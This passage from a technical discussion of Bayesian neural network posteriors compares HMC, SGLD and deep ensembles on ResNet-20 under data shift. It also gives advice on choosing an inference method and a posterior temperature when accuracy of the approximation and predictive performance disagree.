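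The size of the gap on ResNet-20 is less certain. The HMC chains disagreed more on corrupted images than on clean ones, so HMC is a less precise reference for the corrupted images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* acknowledges that regions its chains never found could hold most of the probability. Sommer and Rügamer note that 2024 work by Marek and colleagues on the same kinds of model puts much more emphasis on running many chains in parallel. The high accuracy of SGLD is also unexplained. If SGLD and HMC had both sampled the same posterior accurately, their accuracies would not differ by eight percentage points. SGLD has known biases, so the difference does not show that HMC was wrong. However, nobody has measured how much of the ResNet-20 gap comes from the dead-input mechanism.

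### Choosing a method when the two criteria disagree

If a less accurate approximation predicts better, a practical way to find out whether the model or the approximation is responsible is to generate many datasets from the model's own prior and likelihood, as Wenzel and colleagues did for small networks. If cooling still helps on these datasets, the approximation is the cause, and a better one should improve predictions. If cooling helps only on real data, the prior or likelihood is the more likely cause, and a more accurate approximation could make predictions worse.

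Someone who only needs good predictions can reasonably choose the method and temperature by validation score. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning these before trying different families of simple priors. But a temperature chosen this way may correct for several errors at once, so the result should not be treated as the original model's posterior. This matters when comparing models by their evidence or using the distribution as a prior for new data. Aitchison also warns that needing a lot of cooling may be a sign of a poor prior or inaccurate inference.

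The validation data should include the kinds of data shift expected in use. HMC was more accurate than the deep ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images, so validating only on clean images would have led to choosing HMC, which did worse on corrupted ones. If such shifts are likely and there is no time to design a better prior, a deep ensemble is a safer choice than HMC, even though it approximates the posterior less closely.
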